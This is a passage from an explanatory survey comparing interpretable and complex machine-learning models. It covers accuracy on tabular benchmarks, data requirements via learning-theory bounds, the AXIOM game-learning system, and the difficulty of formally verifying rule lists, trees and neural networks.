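Two models in the same Rashomon set can perform very differently in another hospital or another year. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when this favours the simpler one. They assume that the best possible prediction is the sum of a linear part, which is the same everywhere, and a nonlinear part, which is g_s where the model was trained and g_t where people use it. A flexible model learns the linear part plus g_s, while a linear model learns only the linear part. If the inputs have the same distribution in both places, the difference in squared error at the new place is

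flexible error − linear error = average of g_s² − 2 × average of (g_s × g_t)

Suppose the nonlinear pattern has the same shape in the new place but only a fraction c of its strength, so that g_t = c·g_s. The difference is then (1 − 2c) times the average of g_s². The linear model does better if less than half of the pattern's strength carries over, and otherwise the flexible model does at least as well.

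The pneumonia model shows a jump in risk at age 67. If retirement and insurance rules caused the jump, a flexible model would also predict it in countries where it doesn't exist. An additive model would do the same, because its curves are not limited to straight lines, but a reader could see the jump and remove it. If the cause was biological, a linear model would miss a real effect everywhere.

Lin and colleagues caution that this is one idealised case, and that a linear model has no protection when the unstable relationship is itself linear. The negative weight on asthma in the pneumonia regression was one such relationship.

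### Benchmarks on tables of data

A single task can't show how much accuracy readable models lose in general, so researchers compare models across many datasets. For *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that they judged to be realistic tasks with usable data, each with 500 to 250,000 training cases. According to *Position* (2026), the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome in 30 of them, one of several classes in 8 and a number in 13.

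The benchmark includes one readable model besides linear and logistic regression, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). It is an additive model that can include terms for pairs of inputs, like the one Caruana's team trained on pneumonia patients. The table shows some results for tuned models from the first version of the benchmark. Elo is a rating borrowed from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means a model should win on ten datasets for each one it loses. An untuned random forest has a rating of 1,000. The last column is the average amount by which the best method on each dataset would reduce the model's error.

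| Model | Type | Elo | Average rank | Possible error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,475 | 12.2 | 7.8% |
| TabM | Neural network | 1,455 | 13.0 | 7.7% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,450 | 13.1 | 9.0% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,349 | 17.8 | 9.8% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,236 | 23.3 | 15.0% |
| TorchMLP | Plain neural network | 1,223 | 23.8 | 12.4% |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1,150 | 27.2 | 15.9% |

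CatBoost's lead of 239 Elo points over the additive model means that it should win on about four datasets in five, but Elo doesn't measure the size of those wins. For yes-or-no tasks, the benchmark measures how likely a model is to score a random positive case above a random negative one. If the best method on some dataset ranked 90.0% of such pairs correctly, the averages in the last column would correspond to about 89.2% for CatBoost and 88.2% for the additive model. That one-point difference could matter to a lender with a million customers, while a clinic might accept it in return for graphs that its doctors can correct.

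The additive model also compares well with ordinary neural networks. With default settings it had an Elo of 1,202, against 1,067 and 1,009 for two plain networks. After tuning, its Elo was level with that of TorchMLP, the better of the two, but TorchMLP's average error was closer to the best, which suggests that the additive model lost by wider margins. The newer networks at the top of the table scored higher than the additive model, and their lead grew when Erickson and colleagues combined many tuned versions of each model, which took RealMLP to 1,569 and the additive model to only 1,292. Pretrained networks did best on the smaller datasets.

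These figures are better evidence about additive models in general than about small inspectable ones. The benchmark includes no rule lists, points scores or single decision trees. A single tree would probably rank below the random forest, because people average trees mainly to improve on a single one. The additive model's score is for an average of eight fitted copies, and the ranking doesn't account for how many graphs a reader would have to check. The leaderboard is updated as new models arrive, so the order may have changed since 2025.

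The benchmark leaves out two things that might favour readable models. Erickson and colleagues chose only datasets for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate, so the ranking doesn't show how models perform when conditions change. They also used each dataset's columns as they found them. Rudin argues that the data isn't fixed in this way in real projects. In the New York grid project, reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and correcting them improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm did. The team's most accurate models were sparse ones with carefully constructed inputs.

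The errors that a readable model exposes in the data are a good reason to use one during development, but a weaker reason to deploy it. Once a graph shows that staff entered normal heart rates as zero, anyone can correct the column and train boosted trees on the corrected data. The evidence supports Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is not inevitable, but it also suggests that an additive model will probably be a little less accurate on a typical table of data.

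### Why rules don't work on pixels and sound waves

The columns of a table already mean something, because someone decided that a quantity such as "missed payments in the past year" was worth counting. A model trained on the table uses those choices. An image, by contrast, is a grid of brightness values, and a recording is a long series of air-pressure readings. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, and says that looking for a few important pixels makes no sense.

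An additive model can fail even on an image of two pixels, each black or white, when the task is to say whether there is an edge between them. There is an edge if the pixels differ. If all four possible images are equally common, each pixel is white in half of the images with an edge and in half of those without. Neither pixel alone carries any information about the edge, so the model's best-fitting curves are flat and it can only guess.

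Adding a term for the pair would solve this, but the number of pairs grows quickly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which form about 11 billion pairs, and recognising an ear or a wheel takes many more than two pixels at once. Rules about particular pixels also stop applying when an object moves. If a cat moves slightly to the left, its ear falls on different pixels, so a tree would need separate branches for every place the ear might be.

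Sound is similar. Delaying a steady 1,000-hertz tone by half a millisecond reverses the sign of every reading, but a listener hears the same tone. A rule such as "if the 5,000th reading is above zero" therefore doesn't help identify what is playing.

Seet and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the order of the inputs matters. Swapping two columns of a table loses no information, so a model that treats each column separately gives up little. The information in an image or a sentence lies largely in how neighbouring parts are arranged. A neural network can learn to detect an edge, combine edges into shapes, and use the same detector at every position. Seet and colleagues think trees can't match networks on large image and language tasks because trees test one input at a time.

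Language is a partial exception because words, unlike pixels, already have meanings. You can tell quite a lot about an email from the word "refund". *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (Alvero, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revisited an earlier study that turned 238,892 college admissions essays into fairly interpretable features and used a linear model to predict information about the applicants. Newer text methods did not meaningfully improve on the earlier study's results.

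This is probably because many words in a long essay each provide a little evidence about the writer, and a weighted sum combines such evidence well. It would do worse on a question whose answer depended on a single "not". It also could not write the essay, which is the kind of task large language models are built for.

One response is to let a network process the raw input and make only the last step readable. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network might score how closely the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, then base its prediction on a weighted sum of these scores. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. A person can check the final sum, but a deep network still calculates the similarity scores, and nobody can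 read how it does so.

### Separating the cost of size from the cost of explanation

A model can lose accuracy because it is small or because its designers required its predictions to be explainable, and most comparisons change both size and explainability at once. Rehman and Mondal (2026), in *SEA-Net*, offer a way to start separating the two effects. They compare their network for time series, such as heartbeat recordings, with an earlier one called MILLET. Both networks show which moments in a series led to the prediction.

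SEA-Net first turns each moment into a list of 64 numbers. A second stage then calculates, for each moment and each class, how much attention to pay and how strongly the moment supports the class. Multiplying the two gives that moment's evidence, and the class's score is the average of its strongest pieces of evidence:

class score = (1/m) × sum of the m largest values of (attention × support)

The explanation is therefore part of the calculation that produces the prediction. The model is still much less interpretable than a rule list, because a reader can see that it relied on a spike halfway through a recording but not how its 41,324 parameters turned that spike into evidence.

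MILLET has 423,707 parameters, 10.3 times as many as SEA-Net. SEA-Net's average accuracy across 85 public datasets was 81.0%. Rehman and Mondal report that this was 1.8 points below MILLET when they trained both in the same way, and they attribute the gap to SEA-Net's smaller size. A wider version of SEA-Net reached 82.9%, slightly above MILLET's 82.7%, with 36% fewer parameters, and still showed its evidence for each moment. Replacing MILLET's explanatory stage with an ordinary one would save only 1,041 parameters, about 0.25% of its total.

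The results fit that account, with some reservations. The wide versions in the main results table have a plainer first stage and combine evidence differently, so size may not be the only thing that changed. MILLET's published accuracy is 84.5%, which Rehman and Mondal could not reproduce with the released code. The small model is 3.5 points below that figure, and even the wide one is below it. The saving of 1,041 parameters shows that the explanatory stage adds few parameters. Measuring how much it reduces accuracy would require training the same network with and without it.

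## Do small models need less training data?

A clinic with 400 patient records might prefer a short rule list even if boosted trees would be more accurate with 40,000. The usual reason is that a procedure choosing among few possible models is less likely to pick one that fits the records by luck. Learning theory makes this precise, but its result depends on how many models training could have chosen, and that number is only loosely related to how many parameters each model has. Some very large networks also learn new tasks from a handful of examples, because they have already learned from other data.

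### Counting the possible models

Let H be the set of models that a training procedure can choose from, and |H| the number of models in it. Suppose that one of them is always right, and that training picks any model with no mistakes on n randomly drawn examples. Call a model bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all cases. A bad model gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all n of them with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad models, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εn). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

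n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A rule list with three rules, each using one of 100 candidate conditions, needs four yes-or-no outputs, one for each rule and one for cases that no rule covers. If conditions may repeat, there are 100 × 100 × 100 × 2⁴ = 16 million possible lists. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the bound is (16.59 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 392 examples.

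The number of examples needed stays low because it grows with the logarithm of the number of possible lists. Increasing the candidate conditions from 100 to 10,000 produces a million times as many lists but raises the requirement only to 668 examples. Each extra rule drawn from the original 100 conditions adds about 106 examples.

The assumption that some list is always right is a strong one. In Broward County, for example, the best rule lists were wrong about a third of the time. A related bound drops the assumption:

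n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With this many examples, every list's error on the training data is probably within ε of its true error. For the same 16 million lists and an ε of five percentage points, that takes about 4,060 examples. Broward County's 6,907 records would be enough, but the clinic has only 400.

### Why a million weights don't need 440 million examples

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the first bound gives about 440 million examples for the same 5% error.

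Real networks can learn from far fewer examples than they have parameters. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image network with about 1.6 million parameters on 50,000 labelled pictures. It classified about 86% of new pictures correctly, even without the usual measures against overfitting. When they trained the same network on random labels, it memorised all 50,000 and did no better than chance on new pictures. The network could therefore have memorised the real labels without learning to classify new pictures, but training on them did teach it to do so.

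The bound covers the worst case, in which training may pick any model that fits, however strange. It also counts every setting of the weights as a separate model, although many settings compute the same function, as the rescaled units in the loan network did. The bound guarantees that n examples are enough, but fewer may also be enough.

A refinement replaces the number of models with the length of a description. Before seeing any data, someone fixes a code that can describe every model in bits, with short codes for some and long ones for others. If training finds a model that fits all the examples and has a description of L bits, the requirement becomes

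n ≥ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Writing out a million weights takes 32 million bits, so the requirement is the same 440 million examples as before. If the trained network had an equivalent description of only 1,000 bits, about 13,900 examples would be enough. Conversely, Boué's function has only one parameter, but that parameter takes 8,000 bits to write down when it stores 1,000 data points. The requirement is then about 111,000 examples, though only those 1,000 were used to set the parameter.

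This explains how a large network could learn from little data, but not why gradient training so often finds functions with short descriptions. Researchers still disagree about the reason. When comparing small and large models, parameter count is a poor guide to how much data each needs.

### How AXIOM learns a game

AXIOM, which the company VERSES and academic co-authors introduced in May 2025, learns to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. It uses four mixture models, with no neural network or gradient training. A mixture model describes data as a set of clusters with simple shapes. A mixture model of adult heights, for instance, might have one bell curve for women and another for men.

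The *slot mixture model* assigns each pixel to an object according to the pixel's colour and position. Ten numbers describe each object: two for position, two for velocity, three for colour, two for width and height, and one for how long the object has been out of sight. A frame of 210 by 160 pixels contains 100,800 numbers. AXIOM allows at most 32 objects, so later stages work with at most 320 numbers per frame.

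The *identity mixture model* sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that whatever AXIOM learns about one red square applies to the others. The *transition mixture model* is a library of motions shared by all objects. Each motion is a linear formula,

next state = D × current state + b

with one set of numbers D and b for falling, another for sliding, and so on.

The *recurrent mixture model* selects the next motion. Each of its clusters represents a kind of situation, defined by an object's position, speed and type, the type of its nearest neighbour, the player's last action and whether points followed. *AXIOM*, the paper by VERSES, the company that designed the system, gives the example of a ball that bounces up after meeting a paddle while the player moves left. AXIOM can form a cluster from one such event.

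All four models grow by the same rule. AXIOM scores a new observation against each existing cluster by taking the logarithm of its probability under that cluster. If every score is below a threshold, AXIOM starts a new cluster centred on the observation. Suppose the threshold is −10 and the only cluster is a bell curve for speed, centred on 10 pixels per frame with a standard deviation of 1. A speed of 12 scores −2.9 and joins that cluster, while a speed of 16 scores −18.9 and starts a new one.

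If AXIOM only added clusters, it would end up with thousands of near-duplicates, so every 500 frames it tries merging similar pairs of clusters in the recurrent model. It tests each merge on data generated from the model and keeps it only if it accounts for rewards and motions at least as well as before. For example, a player who misses the ball in four places might begin with four clusters, each linked to a penalty. After merging, they predict a penalty all along the bottom of the screen, including places where the player has never missed. With merging switched off, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 on one game and from 206 to 48 on another.

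To choose a move, AXIOM simulates up to 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long, and gives each sequence the score

sum over steps t of 0.99ᵗ × (predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain)

Information gain measures how much the imagined events would change what the recurrent model has learned. It leads AXIOM to try unfamiliar situations early on, and it shrinks as the clusters settle. AXIOM carries out the first action of the best-scoring sequence, then plans again. VERSES based the design on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the negative of such a score is called *expected free energy*.

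### The results on ten games

The developers tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten arcade games they had built. Bounce, for example, resembles Pong, and in Cross the player must cross a road full of cars. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn a game, or about 12 minutes of human play. The developers repeated every run with ten random seeds.

The AXIOM paper compares AXIOM with two neural systems known for learning quickly. BBF, with 6.47 million parameters, learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the game. DreamerV3, with 420 million, learns to predict the game and trains on its own predictions. AXIOM ended with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game.

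Soothsayer Analytics, a consultancy, then repeated the AXIOM and DreamerV3 runs and reported averages close to the original ones (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025, *Verses’ AXIOM*). The table gives the total reward (higher is better) over 10,000 steps, averaged over the ten seeds.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, repeated | DreamerV3, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −95 | −108 |
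| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −67 | −29 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −49 | −39 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 180 | 67 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 181 | 70 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 190 | −18 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 209 | 3 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 188 | 204 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −56 | −60 |

AXIOM has a large lead on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, and the repeat runs against DreamerV3 confirm it. The results on these four games are good evidence that a system without a neural network can learn from pixels much faster than two strong neural systems.

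The developers also claim that AXIOM's average reward was higher than or on a par with both networks' in every game. Their own figures contradict this, because both networks averaged more than AXIOM on Cross and Drive. Some of the gaps could be luck, since AXIOM's scores on Cross varied widely between seeds. But DreamerV3's 41-point lead on Cross is about three and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and BBF's 12-point lead on Drive is about five times its standard error. Only BBF's lead on Cross and DreamerV3's on Drive can fairly be called "on par".

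The repeat runs make the second of those harder to defend, because DreamerV3's lead on Drive grew from 4 points to 10. DreamerV3 also scored higher on Impact. Deshpande and colleagues call its gains on Drive and Impact marginal and put them within 1%, which does not match their own averages, since 204 is about 9% more than 188. They describe their report as independent, but it lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES. They did not repeat the BBF runs.

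VERSES reports an average normalised score of 0.77 for AXIOM and 0.48 for DreamerV3. An average is a reasonable summary of ten games, but it doesn't show that AXIOM lost some of them.

The losses seem to come partly from AXIOM's information-gain term, which rewards exploration. Without it, AXIOM's score rose from −68 to −7 on Cross and from −49 to −32 on Drive, which would have beaten both networks. But its score on Bounce fell from 27 to 8. A user could try both versions on each game and keep the better one, but the extra steps of play would count as training data.

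The test also measures how fast each system learns rather than how well it can eventually play. In games where the networks looked no better than random after 10,000 steps, the developers found that the networks improved with more steps.

### Assumptions that match the games

AXIOM's size cannot explain how quickly it learned. The first bound would require about 133 million examples for even 0.3 million parameters at 32 bits each, and AXIOM had 10,000 steps. The bound does not strictly apply, because successive frames of a game are not independent draws. Still, AXIOM finished with 30 to 160 parameters for every step it had played.

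A better explanation for AXIOM's smaller data needs is the knowledge its designers built in. AXIOM starts with the assumptions that the screen shows separate objects, that they move along paths made of roughly straight segments, and that each is affected only by its nearest neighbour, and only at close range. In terms of the bound, these assumptions rule out an enormous number of possible worlds before the first frame. DreamerV3 has to learn from data that the pixels in a red patch tend to move together.

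The team that built AXIOM also built the games, and designed them to fit the model's assumptions. According to VERSES, the objects are single-colour shapes whose motion is piecewise linear, they affect one another only on contact or at short range, at most one interaction happens per frame, and points arrive in the same step as the event that earned them. The company acknowledges that AXIOM's success "stems precisely from this alignment" between its assumptions and the way the games work.

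The games in the experiment were designed to fit AXIOM's assumptions, so it is a fair test of whether correct assumptions save data, and it shows that they can save a great deal. It is much weaker evidence about games that were not designed that way. VERSES gives examples of poor fit from the older Atari games, such as a ball in Pong that periodically disappears and a penalty in Kaboom that arrives long after the mistake. AXIOM's developers regard its hand-engineered assumptions as its main limitation and say the next step is to learn them from data.

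AXIOM's developers also tested what happened when one of its assumptions failed, by changing the colour of every object halfway through Explode. AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its score dipped before recovering. The developers could prevent this by setting it to identify objects by shape alone, which again replaced data with human knowledge.

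### Can anyone read a million parameters?

That repair was possible because AXIOM's parts have defined meanings. An engineer can draw the clusters on the screen and see, for instance, a patch of expected penalties where the player misses the ball, but nobody can do this with DreamerV3's weights.

But AXIOM is not a small inspectable model as defined earlier, because a person cannot read it in full. In Lipton's terms, it is largely decomposable but not simulatable. At one parameter per second, reading 0.3 million parameters would take three and a half days without sleep, and reading 1.6 million would take more than eighteen days. The recurrent model can have up to 5,000 clusters, each with seven average values, a seven-by-seven grid of numbers for how those values vary together, and probabilities for types, actions and rewards.

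It is similar to the hospital readmission model with 4,456 terms. A reader can check any one part, and merging keeps the number of parts down, but the reader could easily miss a harmful cluster that is rarely used. A plan is even harder to check by hand because it depends on hundreds of simulated futures.

### What has followed AXIOM

Da Costa, Ansari and two colleagues (2025) propose a general framework of this kind in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*. Two of the four work at VERSES. The framework's building blocks are hidden Markov models, which jump between a fixed set of states, and switching linear systems like AXIOM's library of motions. The four cite AXIOM as their main evidence that such models can plan from pixels, and list learning from few samples among the abilities already shown. They leave transfer to new conditions for future work, and say that scaling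 still needs testing in environments with more dimensions.

Da Costa and colleagues consider the central problem to be learning a model's structure and parameters together at scale. For ten variables, there are more than 10¹² possible diagrams of which variable influences which. They avoid searching through these by fixing most of the structure in advance and adjusting only four kinds of depth, such as the number of levels of abstraction. In the robotics and behavioural studies they review, people wrote the structure by hand. Under the first bound, choosing among 10¹² structures requires only about 550 more examples at 5% error, which suggests that the difficulty lies more in computing than in data.

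Household robotics would be a harder test than arcade games. VERSES says that a robotics system it lists in *Active Inference Research* outperformed rivals on Habitat, Meta's benchmark for household robots, without pretraining. Outside comparisons remain difficult, though. In October 2026, *JAXbounce* (2026) still attributed a research gap in active inference with continuous quantities, such as position and speed, mainly to the lack of a shared benchmark, and offered another Pong-like game as a start.

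### Networks that did their learning beforehand

A large network can also need very little data for a new task if it has already trained on other tasks. The clearest example is TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues trained its second version, published in *Nature* in 2025, on about 130 million artificial tables. For each table, a program created random cause-and-effect relationships, generated rows from them and hid some of the outcomes, which the network had to predict from the other rows. A clinic, for example, can enter its own records along with a new patient's data, and the network predicts that patient's outcome without changing any of its weights. This version was designed for tables of up to 10,000 rows, and pretrained networks of this kind performed best on the small datasets in the benchmark described earlier.

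A simpler case shows why this works. Suppose a network trains on millions of simulated coins, whose chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After three heads, the network will learn to predict a 4 in 5 chance of heads on the next toss, which is the best prediction. Now suppose that every simulated coin has two heads or two tails. After a single toss, the network will learn to predict with certainty that the next toss will match it. It needs less data from each coin than the first network, but it will make the same prediction for an ordinary coin, whose next toss has only a 1 in 2 chance of matching.

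TabPFN's simulated tables serve the same purpose as the simulated coins. Its designers put their assumptions about real tables into the program that generates the simulated ones, much as AXIOM's designers put theirs into its four models. Training then transferred those assumptions into weights that nobody can read. If a clinic's records follow patterns that the program rarely produces, there is less reason to expect good predictions from few rows.

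Language models draw on other people's text instead. Someone who wants to sort customer emails can put five labelled emails in the prompt, and the model will often label a sixth correctly. The user supplies only five examples, but GPT-3, the 2020 model that made this technique well known, had 175 billion parameters and had already been trained on about 300 billion fragments of words. Much of the information needed about complaints and refunds was in that text. The text may also have included examples of the same task, in which case the model learned from more than five.

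### Small networks that learn puzzles

Two recent networks use neither pretraining on other tasks nor a readable model. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers and relies on reusing them. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It uses the layers to revise the notes several times and then the answer, and then repeats the cycle.

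She trained a version with about 5 million parameters on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, and it solved about 87% of the test puzzles. The first bound would have required more than two billion examples. But the figure of 1,000 is a little misleading, because each puzzle has up to 64 empty cells and she also trained on about 1,000 shuffled copies of each one. For example, swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku gives another valid Sudoku. The copies don't have to be collected, but making them requires a person who knows which changes keep a puzzle valid.

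In one of her comparisons, using four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions to keep computation similar, reduced the score to about 80%. The smaller network therefore generalised better on that task with that amount of data. Its weights have no stated meanings, so a network doesn't have to be readable by people to generalise better.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, also from 2025, uses even less data. It attempts puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. CompressARC starts with random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. Training searches for a network and inputs that encode the known grids in as few bits as possible, and the same network produces the missing grid. With about 76,000 parameters, CompressARC solved 20% of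 the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI.

This training method applies the description-length argument. Three or four pairs of grids cannot determine 76,000 unrelated weights, but they can favour a short rule over a long one. Liao and Gu also designed the network to treat colours interchangeably and to respect rotations and reflections, so it doesn't need to learn those symmetries from examples.

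### Three places the information can come from

The question of how much data a model needs is therefore ambiguous. The table separates data for the task, data used beforehand, and knowledge that people built in.

| System | Data for the task | Data used beforehand | Knowledge built in by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rule list | About 392 cases, if a perfect list exists | None | The 100 candidate conditions |
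| AXIOM | 10,000 steps of one game | None | Objects, linear motion, short-range contact |
| TabPFN (2025) | Up to 10,000 rows | About 130 million artificial tables | The program that generates the tables |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | A handful | About 300 billion word fragments | Little about the particular task |
| Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku | 1,000 puzzles | None | Changes that leave a Sudoku valid |
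| CompressARC | One puzzle | None | Symmetries of colour and position |

GPT-3 appears to need less data than a rule list in the first column alone, but more in the first two combined. Neither comparison includes the contribution of the person who wrote the rule list's conditions.

For the clinic with 400 records, the last column matters most. The figure of 392 holds only if the staff choose the 100 conditions without looking at the outcomes in those records. If they instead search 10,000 possible conditions, such as every cut-off for every blood test, and keep the 100 that best separate the patients who recovered from those who did not, the requirement rises to 668 records. The finished list is just as short, but the requirement depends on how many conditions they searched. A doctor who can name 100 sensible conditions in advance therefore reduces the requirement by 276 records.

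## What can be proved about each kind of model?

A rule list learned from 400 records may be wrong about many patients, but its owner can prove that it will never behave in certain ways. Such proofs take little computation for rule lists and single decision trees because their cases are listed explicitly. Proofs about neural networks can take a great deal of computation, although verification tools now handle some large networks. Proofs about language models face an earlier obstacle because nobody can precisely state most of the properties they would like to prove.

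### Checking a rule list or a tree

Suppose a lender wants to know that the loan rule list never predicts default for an applicant who has missed at most two payments and owes at most 40% of a year's income. Only the three rules or the final "otherwise" can decide a case, so there are four things to check:

1. Rule 1 requires three missed payments, so it cannot apply.
2. Rule 2 may apply, but it predicts repayment.
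3. Rule 3 requires debt above 40% of income, so it cannot apply.
4. If no rule applies, the list predicts repayment.

The specification therefore holds for every such applicant, including those the lender has never met. The same procedure can also show that a specification is false. If the lender had hoped that nobody with five years in the job would be predicted to default, an applicant with five years in the job and three missed payments would be a counterexample, because rule 1 comes before rule 2 and predicts default for anyone with three missed payments.

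Trees can be checked in the same way. Each leaf covers a box of possible inputs, such as debt between 20% and 40% of income and at least five years in the job. For each leaf, the checker tests whether any input in the specified set can reach it and, if so, whether the specification allows its prediction. The work grows in proportion to the number of leaves. Checking a leaf twenty questions deep takes about twenty comparisons, so even a tree with a million such leaves, which nobody could read, is easy to verify: it takes about twenty million comparisons, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

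A specification that compares two applicants takes longer to check. To prove that more debt never lowers the predicted risk, the checker may have to consider pairs of leaves. A million leaves form about 500 billion pairs, and checking that many is slow but feasible.

### Why networks are harder

A very small network shows the difficulty. Let a and b be any two numbers between 0 and 1, and let ReLU be the function that replaces negative values with zero:

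y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The simplest way to bound y is to follow the range of possible values through the network. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit outputs something between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose. The two units can never both be on, because b − a is negative whenever a − b is positive, and the interval calculation does not take this into account.

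Splitting on the sign of a − b recovers this fact. If a is at least b, the second unit is off and y = a − b. If a is less than b, the first unit is off and y = b − a. In both cases y is at most 1, so the true maximum is 1. A checker using intervals alone could not prove that y never exceeds 1.5, but it could after one split.

In this example one split settles both units, but in general each undecided unit can double the number of cases, as in the loan network. Twenty undecided units can produce a million cases, whereas a tree would need a million leaves to have that many. Verification time grows in proportion to size for a tree but can grow exponentially for a network.

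Good tools avoid most of the splitting by using better bounds. If z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The a's and b's cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. Usually some gap remains. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that the bounds become looser with each layer because each layer's bounds depend on the previous layer's. Many tools therefore alternate between bounding and splitting, a procedure called *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds and stop if these settle the question. Otherwise, they split an undecided unit or an input range in two and try again on each half.

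The size of the input region also matters. If a lies between 0.8 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.2, then a − b is at least 0.6. The first unit is then always on and the second always off, so plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range for the same network without splitting into cases.

### The worst case for networks and for sums of trees

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, who built the verification tool Reluplex, argued that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete. This means every known method takes exponential time on some cases, and a method that was always fast would also solve thousands of other problems that people have failed to solve quickly. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws they had found in both halves of the proof and showed that the result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer.

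One half of the proof must show that a violation is easy to confirm once someone supplies the right evidence. That evidence can be a list of which units are on and which are off, rather than a bad input, whose real-number values might take too long to write out. Once the on and off units are fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly find a bad input if that pattern allows one.

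The other half turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the type called 3-SAT lists conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and asks whether any assignment satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

outputs 1 if an assignment breaks this condition and 0 if it doesn't. Adding one such unit for each condition counts the broken ones. A network also accepts values between 0 and 1, but ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. A second output can add up these terms and so rule out everything in between. Asking whether both outputs can be zero at once is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

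NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and existing tools can solve some networks built from such puzzles. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 100 of them, half with a solution and half without. Three tools got all 100 right. A fourth found all 50 solutions but proved that no solution exists in only 9 of the other 50 cases, since it is usually harder to prove that there is no counterexample than to find one.

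Sums of trees have the same worst case. The condition on x₁, x₂ and x₃ can also be written as a tree three questions deep, and with one such tree for each condition, the sum is the number of conditions that hold. Finding out whether the sum can reach its maximum means finding out whether all the conditions can hold at once, which is the same puzzle. Alex Kantchelian and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2016, and in 2019 Hongge Chen and colleagues contrasted it with a fast method for single trees. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of leaves, though many of these are impossible because the trees test the same inputs. The boosted trees that did well on tables of data are therefore hard to verify as well as hard to read.

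Additive models are much easier to verify. Each curve has its own input, so the highest possible score is the sum of the highest points of the curves. Terms for pairs of inputs complicate this, because the input value that gives the highest score in one heat map may not do so in another. The problem again becomes hard in general when many pairs overlap, but the ten pairs in the pneumonia model should be easy to handle.

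### The cost of explaining a decision

A person refused a loan usually wants an answer about their own case rather than a proof about all applicants. In 2020 Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet and colleagues worked out how hard it is to compute such answers for models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
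|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs whose change would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | As hard as proving that a puzzle has no solution |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Believed to be harder than NP-complete |
| If only some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a positive decision? | Fast | A hard counting problem | A hard counting problem |

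The sleep apnea score shows why the third question is easy for a linear model. The 65-year-old woman with hypertension scored 2, and anyone above 1 goes for testing. We find the shortest reason by starting from the lowest possible score, which is −6 for a woman under 60 with no other risk factors, and adding the patient's facts, largest increase first. Her age raises the score to −2, and her hypertension raises it to 2. Being 60 or over and having hypertension is therefore enough to send any patient for testing, regardless of sex or weight.

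No comparably quick method is known for trees, because an input may matter on some branches and not on others. Barceló and colleagues' results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models, but they don't rank trees and linear models overall, since trees are better for counting and linear models for finding the shortest reason. Points scores also avoid the counting problem, because their small whole numbers allow only a few possible totals.

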